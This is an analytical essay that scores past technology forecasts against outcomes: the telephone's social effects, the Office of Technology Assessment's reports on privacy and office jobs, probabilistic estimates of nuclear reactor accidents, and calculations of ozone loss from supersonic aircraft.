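The forecast that the telephone would take business from the post office is hard to score, because doing so requires an estimate of how much mail there would have been without telephones. The US Postal Service was delivering far more mail a century after Bell's patent than in 1876, which seems to contradict the forecast. But the country had also grown enormously, and its businesses might have sent even more letters if they had not been able to telephone. There was no comparable country without telephones to use for the estimate.

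The telephone also had opposing effects. It made it easier to live in a suburb and keep in touch with the city, as forecasters had said. But it also concentrated work in the city centre by making tall office buildings practical, because firms on the upper floors no longer needed a stream of messengers using the lifts. Doctors could give advice without visiting, though patients could also summon them more easily. People no longer had to put private matters in writing, but strangers could ring them at dinner. A forecaster who predicted only one of the effects in any of these examples can claim to have been right.

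Pool was also troubled that, even by 1976, historians and social scientists had produced very few serious analyses of the telephone's social effects. His group could easily check when automatic exchanges or long-distance lines had arrived. But it had no agreed account of how the telephone had affected loneliness or democracy, so its verdicts on those subjects depend far more on its members' judgement.

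### Privacy and security in OTA's computer reports

Pool sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981). The study covered nationwide computer systems that hold information about people or institutions, such as the FBI's crime records and the networks that approve credit card payments. Most of its policy discussion covers issues that Congress might face, but some statements are definite enough to check.

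One of OTA's 1981 forecasts was that by the end of the 1980s most computers, even small ones, would be connected to a communication network at least part of the time. OTA's staff were right about the trend but expected it too soon for home computers, although many offices had networks well before homes did. In 1997, 37 per cent of American households had a computer and 19 per cent had online access, so roughly half of the households with computers were connected. Under the 30 per cent rule that Mullins used, a forecast made in 1981 for 1990 would have had to come true by about 1993.

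OTA's staff observed that the federal government dealt with each kind of record separately, so they expected Congress to face "a long series of privacy bills." They named banking, medicine, credit, insurance, criminal justice and electronic mail as likely subjects. Congress passed laws covering electronic mail in 1986, video rental records in 1988, children's data online in 1998 and financial records in 1999, and a 1996 law led to rules for medical records. The prediction was accurate, but perhaps not very difficult, since the staff assumed that Congress would keep dealing with each kind of record separately.

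In 1981 OTA made the bolder prediction that people would increasingly encounter systems that collected information about them without their knowledge or consent. This prediction has held up very well. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission examined a random sample of American websites and found that more than half let outside companies place cookies, small files that can track a visitor from site to site. OTA's staff had been thinking of things like electronic door locks that record who enters a building. They did not foresee the World Wide Web, which did not exist yet and would do most to make the prediction come true.

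The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that federal databases would be "highly attractive to theft, manipulation, or eavesdropping", and that systems would become harder to secure as they grew more complicated. Congress passed a computer security law for federal agencies in 1987. In 2015 the government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. The theft happened even though agencies had taken some precautions, so the warning counts as correct. It is harder to say how many other thefts the precautions prevented.

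The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) returned to federal records in 1986 with *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy*, which a companion OTA study describes as the third part of an assessment of federal information technology and civil liberties. Its main subject was computer matching, in which an agency compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both, such as welfare claimants who are also on a payroll. OTA warned that the growth of matching and networking was creating what amounted to a national database covering most Americans, with the social security number as the common identifier. It also judged that these practices had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974.

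The government later moved in the direction OTA described. In 1996 Congress created the National Directory of New Hires, which collects employment and wage records for most American workers so that officials can find parents who owe child support. Whether this amounts to a "national database" depends on the definition, because the government still keeps many separate systems and links them for particular purposes.

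Congress also acted on the problem OTA had raised, passing a law in 1988 that required agencies to make written agreements before matching records and to check the results before cutting anyone's benefits. The law probably prevented some wrongful cuts, but nobody ran the old system alongside the new one, so we don't know how much harm it prevented.

### Jobs in the automated office

In 1981, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote that it was still uncertain whether computers would raise or lower total employment, a statement no later figure could prove wrong. They took a position four years later in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), which covered the workplaces of about 45 million Americans and looked fifteen years ahead. Vary Coates, who directed the project, had earlier worked on a retrospective assessment of submarine telegraph cables. She argued in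 a talk at MIT that office automation was a fundamental transformation and not just better equipment, according to Arulampalam's write-up in *The American Workplace in the Information Age* (1986).

Her team expected the effects to arrive in stages. At first an organisation uses the new machine to replace an old one or to replace workers, while its procedures still suit the old way of working. This mismatch can slow productivity growth or even reduce productivity. The organisation then adapts by reorganising departments and changing whom it hires. Finally it starts to do things that were impossible before. For example, firms that had computerised their own accounts began to sell data processing to others.

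This was a good guide to what happened to productivity. OTA's staff wrote that many organisations were still at the first stage in 1985, and that office productivity should increase significantly by the mid-1990s. Output per hour in American business grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, which puzzled economists because computers were already in wide use. It then grew by close to 3 per cent a year for about a decade. Economists attribute a good part of the faster growth to computers, but these figures cover the whole economy, so they don't show how much productivity rose in offices.

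Computers reduced the labour needed to handle a given amount of information, but they also made information cheaper, so organisations would want more of it. OTA's staff said that which effect on employment would be stronger was a judgement call. They thought the number of office jobs would most likely grow more slowly, and perhaps eventually fall.

Other forecasters were more optimistic. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* cites a Labor Department estimate that clerical work would add 4.8 million jobs by 1990 and be the fastest-growing occupation of the decade.

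The federal household survey counted 16.4 million clerical and administrative support workers in 1983 and 18.7 million in 2000. This was an increase of 14 per cent, while total employment grew by 34 per cent. The gain of about 2.3 million clerical jobs was roughly half what the Labor Department had expected by 1990. A separate survey of employers shows that the number of office and administrative support jobs then fell, from about 23 million in 2000 to fewer than 19 million in 2023, although changes in the job categories explain some of the drop.

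OTA therefore made the better forecast for clerks, but it was less accurate about managers. Its staff argued that automation could let each manager supervise more people, so that a given volume of work would need fewer managers. The number of executives, administrators and managers rose from 10.8 million in 1983 to 19.8 million in 2000. OTA's definition of office work included them, and if "office jobs" means all desk jobs, the predicted fall did not happen. The argument about managers also applied only to a given volume of work, and the volume grew, so the rise in their number does not disprove it.

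Even the successful prediction about clerical jobs is weaker evidence of computers' effects than it appears. Two recessions and the movement of work abroad also reduced clerical employment after 2000, and the raw totals do not separate those causes from automation.

OTA's staff made several other predictions in the same report that later evidence can test.

| Prediction in 1985 | What happened | Result |
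|---|---|---|
| By the mid-1990s nearly every office will have a computer, with at least one terminal for every two or three office workers | In 1993 nearly half of all employed Americans used a computer at work, and the share was higher among office workers | Right |
| Clerical work at home, then done by a few thousand people, could increase significantly within a few years | About 3 per cent of workers of all kinds worked mainly from home in 2000 and 6 per cent in 2019. The figure reached 18 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic | Much too early |
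| Firms could send far more data entry abroad, but this will probably stop growing if machines learn to read documents | India's software and business services firms employed over two million people by 2010, many of them in programming and call centres | Right that office work would move abroad, but too narrow about which work |
| There is no good reason to fear that computer screens harm pregnancies | In 1991 federal researchers reported no more miscarriages among telephone operators who used screens than among those who did not | Right to treat the fear as a false alarm |
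| Small computers and work outside the office make data easier to lose or steal | In 2006 a burglar took equipment holding the records of 26.5 million people, mostly veterans, from a government analyst's home | Correct warning |

The prediction about pregnancies is unusual because OTA's staff rejected a widespread fear. Clusters of miscarriages among women who worked at screens had caused serious concern, and scientists had not explained them. An agency could easily have protected its reputation by writing that the screens "may" be dangerous. OTA's staff were more cautious about stress, which they said "may emerge as the greatest public health problem among office workers". That prediction is almost impossible to score because it has no date and no measure of "greatest".

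### Verdicts on OTA's record

Early reviewers of technology assessment mostly asked whether it was useful. In *Assessing Technology Assessment*, a paper for RAND, Hederman (1975) compared eleven assessments with his model of a successful assessment process. He advised assessors to narrow their scope and to take sides when necessary. He described the alternative that many supporters favoured as "broad, comprehensive, objective, and unusable". He did not examine whether the assessments' predictions had come true, and for most of them it would have been too early to tell.

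OTA largely did the opposite of what Hederman advised, producing broad studies without recommendations. Narrower studies might also have made its predictions easier to check, since a narrow question is more likely to have a definite answer. The effect of taking sides is less certain, because advocates tend to make clearer claims but also have a reason to exaggerate.

Reviewers of OTA disagreed about its quality. Bunk, a website on American history, reports that congressional auditors credited the office in 1977 with "significant contributions in areas of concern to Congress". The journalist Donald Lambro called its studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". Neither based that judgment on a count of predictions that came true, and a study's usefulness or influence doesn't show whether it was accurate.

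The dispute over President Reagan's missile defence plan does not settle the matter either, because nobody could test the staff's doubts about whether the shield would stop a Soviet attack. The government never completed it, and the Soviet Union no longer exists.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Technology Assessment Assignment* (2005) asked students to read old assessments, including three by OTA, and say what the assessors got right, got wrong and missed. One student, Lewis (2005), reviewed the 1981 report *Computer-Based National Information Systems* in a paper of the same name. He called its concerns "amazingly accurate" but wrote that its conclusions "did not stand the test of time". He thought the assessors had underestimated how well the market would solve problems such as incompatible systems, and had not foreseen that personal computers would let ordinary people use government data.

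Lewis's complaint about personal computers is only partly fair, since OTA's staff did predict that small computers would become common at home and give their owners access to distant databases. His criticism of the report's emphasis is more justified, because the staff named computer crime and software copying as important but analysed neither in much detail. It's hard to say whether that counts as a correct warning or a missed harm. Lewis had no rule for deciding, and without one the same reader could both praise and dismiss the report.

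A student essay and a few checks on three reports cannot establish how accurate OTA was overall. Showing that its assessments were reliable or shoddy would require a study similar to Mullins's work on technology forecasts, with a sample of reports not chosen for their fame, a list of their predictions, and a scoring rule fixed in advance. It would also require a separate list of harms that actually occurred. The reports are available, and the OTA Archive's *OTA Publications* indexes them by year from 1974 to 1996.

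## Nuclear reactor accidents

People who assessed nuclear power tried to give probabilities, which OTA's staff rarely did. In 1957 the US government described the worst accident a reactor could have, and by 1975 it had calculated how often such accidents would happen. Later accidents provide a rough test of that calculation.

The main danger comes from the uranium fuel in the reactor's core. The fuel keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction, so if cooling water runs out, it can melt and release radioactive material. The core-damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year.

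### A worst case without a probability

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate this. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the resulting report, WASH-740. In the report's worst case, a reactor lost its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. Brookhaven estimated that such an accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage.

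The AEC had no method for calculating the likelihood of such an accident, so it polled experts and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that one could be calculated.

Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had become larger, and the new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped to put this figure in context by adding probabilities. One estimate, based on very little operating data, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. Another, based partly on judgement, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish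 the update.

### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a much larger study. According to Wellock, the agency's leaders hoped it would supplant WASH-740. Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram, which Wellock illustrates with a parachute jump. The probabilities below are invented.

An event tree starts with an initiating event and traces what could happen next. For example, the initiating event could be someone jumping from an aeroplane. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it fails, the jumper lands safely if the reserve opens and dies if it doesn't. The probability of the path that ends in death is the chance that the main parachute fails multiplied by the chance that the reserve then fails.

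A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. If either of two causes could produce the failure alone, analysts add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. They multiply the probabilities if the failure requires both causes.

| Failure | Cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic opener fails | Battery is dead (2 in 100) or altimeter is faulty (3 in 100) | 5 in 100 |
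| Reserve does not deploy | Rip cord breaks (1 in 100) and automatic opener fails (5 in 100) | 5 in 10,000 |
| Reserve fails | It does not deploy (5 in 10,000) or it tangles (15 in 10,000) | 20 in 10,000 |

If a main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and the reserve then fails once in 500 uses, both fail in 2 jumps per million. People can calculate this without having seen a double failure, which is why the method appealed to those studying an accident that had never happened in a commercial reactor.

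The total is too low if the analysts forget a path, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Suppose they didn't consider that once in 100,000 jumps, a half-open main parachute wraps around the reserve. That adds 10 deaths per million jumps, so the true risk is 12 in a million, six times the calculated risk.

A shared cause of failure can distort the estimate more. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the parachutes fail independently, but the same tired person may have packed both. If 5 per cent of the main parachute's failures come from a packing error that also ruins the reserve, those errors alone cause 50 deaths per million jumps. The total is then about 52 per million, 26 times the calculated risk, even if every figure in the table is right.

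Reactors have had failures like this. Wellock mentions a manufacturing defect that disabled the emergency shutdown relays at a West German plant. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators had to make emergency repairs to the systems they needed to shut the reactor down safely.

Analysts usually calculate core-damage frequency as λ × *p*, where λ is the rate at which dangerous events begin and *p* is the fraction of time the protective equipment is out of action. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, show that the correct formula also includes the covariance between the two. If poor maintenance both causes more breakdowns and leaves more backup equipment out of order, the covariance is positive and λ × *p* underestimates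 the frequency. Wortman and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop using the figure. That seems too strong, because they show the direction of the error but not its size, and a small error would matter little.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Rasmussen's study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. By the time it was ready, Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000. With 100 reactors running, the central estimate meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

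Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident that would quickly kill 100 or more people at one in 10 million per reactor-year, and the largest toll they calculated was 3,300. In the executive summary, they wrote that an accident at one of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite strike was.

The AEC had wanted reassurance, but some of the results were unwelcome. Rasmussen's team estimated that a meltdown was about 50 times more likely than officials had long assumed, which was about one in a million. The team also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

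Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and said it should be used more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain its team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

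One of their examples was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one rod's failure makes the other two fail 1 per cent of the time, it is one in a million. Rasmussen's team had no good way of choosing between these figures, so they took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

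Critics also objected that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. Lewis and colleagues did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, and they pointed out that no one can prove that a set of trees is complete. Rasmussen's team also overstated some of the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done at Browns Ferry. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

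The commissioners accepted the review and withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary in a policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). They no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, though they still supported wider use of the method.

The next month, the chairman told a House subcommittee that the industry's safety record supported the NRC's approach. The summary of *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Hendrie, 1979) puts that record at about 440 reactor-years. This was too short to be very reassuring, because even if one reactor in 1,000 melted down each year, there would be a 64 per cent chance of no meltdowns in 440 reactor-years.

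### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a month after this testimony, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed the valve as closed. The operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps they needed. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation reached the public.

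Rasmussen's team had correctly said that small leaks and operator error were major sources of risk, and that the containment could limit the harm. They had not predicted the exact sequence of events at Three Mile Island, and neither of the two reactors they studied was of the same make. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the findings about small leaks and human error. The accident is therefore best classified as a harm that assessors had predicted but the regulator had not done enough to prevent.

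The accident restored the study's reputation, and the NRC gradually came to use its method much more. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, later said Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequency estimates were "more or less right".

### The estimate against the accident record

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) counts three to five core-damage events in the history of nuclear power. The accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the total depends on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one event or three.

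By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts, *m*, is 14,500 / 20,000, or about 0.7. If core melts happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

| Core-damage frequency | Expected events in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
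|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (low end of the study's range) | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 0.7 | between 3 and 4% |
| 1 in 4,000 (high end of the study's range) | 3.6 | 70% |

The central estimate was therefore probably too low, but three accidents is well within the range Rasmussen's team gave. That is a better result than people might have expected from the Lewis review.

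The comparison has several weaknesses. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a proper containment building, and Rasmussen's team had studied only two American plants. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The team's estimate implied an average of 0.25 melts over that period and about a 22 per cent chance of at least one, so the one melt is little evidence against it.

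Fukushima is harder to dismiss, because its reactors were of the same general type as one of the two the team studied. One earthquake and tsunami disabled three reactors there, so counting them as three independent events would exaggerate the evidence. But the shared cause is also a reason to doubt the estimate. As Sornette and colleagues point out, analysts usually model one reactor at a time, and so they leave out disasters that strike a whole site.

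Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to a core melt, which is what happened at Fukushima. The NRC issued a rule on such power losses in 1988. The forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* notes that the study also mentioned tidal waves, but cautions that many things in its 21 volumes can look prophetic in hindsight. The warning about power is more impressive because the team had singled it out.

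Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the record look worse. No further core melt had occurred by 2024, when the total reached about 20,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more core melts by then was about 8 per cent. But the count leaves out partial meltdowns at a few early reactors of other designs, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

The study also changed the risk it was meant to measure. The largest single source of core-melt risk it found in one of the two reactors was a problem with check valves, and by 1978 operators had dealt with this problem in the reactors it affected. Fixes like this probably prevented some later accidents, so the accident rate in 1975 may have been higher than the later record suggests.

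### Industry's reply and later statistics

Defenders of the study argued that experience already limited how wrong it could be. *WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper based on work for the electricity industry's research institute, compared the study's core-melt probability with the operating record of American and foreign reactors, and one version also included US Navy reactors. It concluded that the probability could be at most four times too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., gave nearly the same limit but concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. In a review of the 1974 draft published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulatory staff had also thought the accident probabilities generally too high.

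The limit of four has held up fairly well. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is a rate of about one in 4,800, four times the study's estimate. With so few accidents, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below the estimate to 12 times as high. The claim that the estimate was 12 times too high has held up poorly. If it were right, the chance of even one core melt by 2011 would have been less than one in ten.

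Another approach is to study every accident on record instead of using the trees. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They converted all harm to dollars, valuing each death at $6 million. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell after the 1970s and again after Chernobyl, to 0.002 or 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one a year worldwide.

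After 1980 the typical accident became smaller, but the largest ones became more extreme. Wheatley and colleagues found that the chance of an accident above $20 million costing at least $*x* million is roughly (20/*x*)^0.55. Under this rule, accidents costing at least ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer, so a few disasters account for most of the damage. Fukushima alone made up nearly 60 per cent of the total.

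From these patterns they calculated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, as Chernobyl within 27 and as Fukushima within 50. They warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". No accident as costly as Three Mile Island occurred in the first 10 years, but they had put the chance of that at 50 per cent, so it is weak evidence for or against their estimate.

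Wheatley and colleagues also report the objections of the specialists who build the trees. They say that most of their studies cover only certain kinds of failure, so critics should not read the results as the total risk. They also say that old accidents are a poor guide to present reactors, because engineers fix the weaknesses each accident reveals. Both points are reasonable, but in making the first, the specialists concede much of the criticism, because the 1975 executive summary presented its figures as the risk to the public.

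Rasmussen's team was also far too optimistic about financial losses and the area that would have to be evacuated, even though nobody at Fukushima died quickly from radiation. The team put the largest possible property damage at about $14 billion, or roughly $60 billion in 2013 dollars, with odds of one in a billion per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that Fukushima cost about $166 billion. Their total includes more kinds of loss and covers three melted reactors, but the gap is still large. Rasmussen's team expected the worst accident to force people out of 290 square miles, and the evacuated area around Fukushima was more than 400 square miles.

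### A thousand reactors and cheap power

Promoters of nuclear power also predicted benefits. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", though some historians think he had fusion in mind. By the early 1970s the AEC expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000. The *Reactor Safety Study* included a question about the chance of a meltdown in 2000 "if we have 1000 reactors operating". It answered that multiplying the 1975 risk per reactor by 1,000 would be wrong, because later reactors would probably be safer.

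In 2000 the United States had just over 100 reactors, about a tenth of the number forecast, and they supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. The forecast was based on electricity demand continuing to double about every ten years, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled roughly half of the reactors they had ordered.

Reactors also cost more than expected. The US Energy Information Administration found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, excluding interest. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, about double the original budget, and started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

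The promise of cheap nuclear power proved false, at least for new American plants. The growth forecast is harder to classify. France got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 2000, so large-scale use was technically possible, but American utilities did not find it worth the price. Part of that price came from stricter safety rules, so fear of accidents helped make the forecast wrong.

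### Deaths compared with coal

Many fears about nuclear power were exaggerated, judging by the harm it has done per unit of electricity. Our World in Data, a research website based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

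The nuclear figure depends heavily on the death toll from Chernobyl. About 30 people died within months, and a group led by the World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. Some estimates for all of Europe reach 60,000. Nuclear plants have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1960s, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. Coal would still be about 40 times as deadly. Coal plants with modern filters kill fewer people than average, but probably not few enough to close that gap.

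Fear of accidents probably caused deaths where it led countries to burn coal instead of building reactors. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Their figure depends on what people would have burned instead, which nobody can know exactly. WASH-740 and the *Reactor Safety Study* concentrated on accidents and did not compare the deaths from nuclear power with the deaths from the coal that would replace it.

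## Supersonic aircraft, CFCs and the ozone layer

Scientists who assessed threats to the ozone layer in the 1970s had less data than Rasmussen's team, which could look up how often pumps and valves had failed. They had to predict how the upper atmosphere would respond to new gases, and nobody had yet measured many of the chemical reactions involved. They first studied the exhaust of supersonic airliners, and then chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Their basic warning about CFCs was right, although over two decades their estimates of ozone loss doubled, shrank and, for the aircraft, briefly changed to a gain.

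### How nitrogen oxides and chlorine destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃). Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Nitric oxide (NO) from an aircraft engine takes one atom from an ozone molecule and becomes nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). The nitrogen dioxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces more ordinary oxygen and turns the nitrogen dioxide back into nitric oxide. Chlorine (Cl) destroys ozone in the same way, by turning into chlorine monoxide (ClO) and back. Each nitric oxide molecule or chlorine atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times, so a little gas can destroy a lot of ozone. Below about 13 kilometres, nitrogen oxides have the opposite effect, because they react with methane in sunlight to make ozone, much as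 they do in city smog.

### The aircraft warnings of 1971

In the late 1960s the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic airliner and planned to help build a fleet of 500 to 800. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991), a review for NASA, describes a political debate that was mostly about cost and sonic booms. Ozone came up late. In December 1970 a scientist named Harrison published a calculation that water vapour from 500 aircraft would reduce the world's ozone by about 3 per cent.

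On 18 and 19 March 1971 a Commerce Department advisory board brought experts together in Boulder, Colorado, to discuss the environmental effects of supersonic aircraft. Engineers told them that 500 aircraft would burn 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year and emit 42 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel. A year earlier the chemist Paul Crutzen had proposed that nitrogen oxides help control the natural amount of ozone, but nobody at the meeting mentioned his paper. In the closing session someone moved that "the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone may not be neglected", but the experts voted the motion down by a wide margin.

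Early assessors of supersonic aircraft worried about water vapour in the exhaust, but nitrogen oxides were the greater threat to ozone. In 1989, modellers calculated that water vapour alone from the same amount of fuel would reduce ozone by only 0.09 per cent, while nitrogen oxides could reduce it by a hundred times as much.

Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, published an estimate later in 1971. He could not calculate how the exhaust would spread, so he assumed that it spread evenly around the globe and tried six vertical spreads, from 1 to 16 kilometres. He also assumed that the aircraft flew at 20 kilometres, that their nitrogen oxides stayed in the stratosphere for two years, and that the engines emitted 15 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel, about a third of the engineers' figure. The calculated ozone losses ran from 3 to 23 per cent, which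 he summarised as 13 per cent, give or take 10. If the exhaust built up along busy routes to ten times the average, the local loss could reach 50 per cent.

Johnston's range covers different assumptions about one unknown, so it does not show how likely each loss was. But even with the low emission figure he chose, the loss was not negligible, which was enough to show that the Boulder vote had been a mistake.

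Congress had already stopped funding the aircraft. The House voted against further funding on the first day of the Boulder meeting, and the Senate did the same within a week. Johnston's paper appeared in August, so his warning cannot have been the reason for the votes.

### The Climatic Impact Assessment Program and the change of sign

Congress responded to the ozone question by ordering a large study, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP), which the Department of Transportation ran from 1972 to 1975. Its scientists measured nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, many of them for the first time, and confirmed Crutzen's proposal. One modelling study that CIAP supported used Johnston's fuel and emission figures with a more realistic pattern of winds. It estimated that ozone would fall by 12 per cent globally and by 25 per cent in the worst-affected area. CIAP recommended that manufacturers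 redesign engines to emit a sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

A single laboratory measurement then overturned these results. Researchers found that nitric oxide reacts with the hydroperoxyl radical (HO₂) about 30 times faster than chemists had thought. The reaction produces hydroxyl (OH), which turns nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, a compound that does not attack ozone. The reaction also speeds up the smog chemistry that makes ozone at lower altitudes.

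In *An Assessment of the Effect of Supersonic Aircraft Operations on the Stratospheric Ozone Content*, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues (1978) used rate data from 1977 NASA workshops. They calculated that 100 aircraft flying at 20 kilometres would increase the world's ozone by 0.03 to 0.12 per cent. CIAP had calculated a loss of 0.88 per cent for 100 large aircraft at the same altitude.

The gain did not last. When chemists remeasured the whole family of hydrogen reactions with better methods, the calculated effect became a loss again.

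| Calculation | Fleet | Altitude | Nitric oxide per kg of fuel | Change in the world's ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston, 1971 | 500 aircraft burning 77 billion kg of fuel a year | 20 km | 15 g | −13%, give or take 10 |
| Study supported by CIAP, 1975 | 77 billion kg a year | Stratosphere, in a northern flight corridor | 15 g | −12% |
| Poppoff and colleagues, 1978 | 100 aircraft burning about 10 billion kg a year | 20 km | About 10 g | +0.03 to +0.12% |
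| Johnston and two co-workers, 1989 | Boeing's proposed fleet, about 71 billion kg a year | 20 km | 39.5 g | About −15% |

The scenarios differ too much to compare the figures in the last column directly. The fleet in the 1978 calculation would have emitted about a twelfth as much nitrogen oxide as the fleet in Johnston's, so its effect would have been small in any case. The 1971 and 1989 figures, 13 and 15 per cent, are close partly by coincidence, since the engines in the 1989 scenario emitted more than twice as much nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel.

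Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory provided a better test by repeatedly recalculating how one hypothetical fleet would affect ozone as knowledge of the chemistry changed. The fleet burned 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year at an altitude of 20 kilometres and emitted 20 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel. Johnston and colleagues report that the scientists calculated an ozone loss in the mid-1970s, a gain from about 1978 to 1980, and a loss in all later calculations. By 1988 the calculated loss was about the same size as in 1974.

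The early assessors had also been much too sure of their numbers. CIAP put the uncertainty in its estimate at about 20 per cent, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put it at a factor of two for flights near 20 kilometres. Within three years the estimate had changed by much more than either range. Poppoff and colleagues wrote that such limits "were not useful either to scientists or to administrators" and declined to give any. They were right to be careful, because when they tripled the rate of one uncertain reaction in their model, it again predicted large ozone losses.

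The predicted net change in ozone was so unstable because it was a small difference between two larger numbers. In the 1978 model, the aircraft destroyed ozone high up and created it lower down in nearly equal amounts, so a modest error in either amount could turn a net loss into a net gain, or the reverse.

Altitude mattered just as much. In the 1989 model, the same exhaust destroyed 7.6 per cent of the world's ozone if aircraft released it between 18 and 21 kilometres, but 0.7 per cent if they released it between 15 and 18. Under a second set of assumptions about how air mixes, which had seemed equally plausible, the loss at the lower altitude was 0.01 per cent. The modeller chose between the two sets by checking which better reproduced the spread of radioactive carbon from the nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962, but neither fitted very well.

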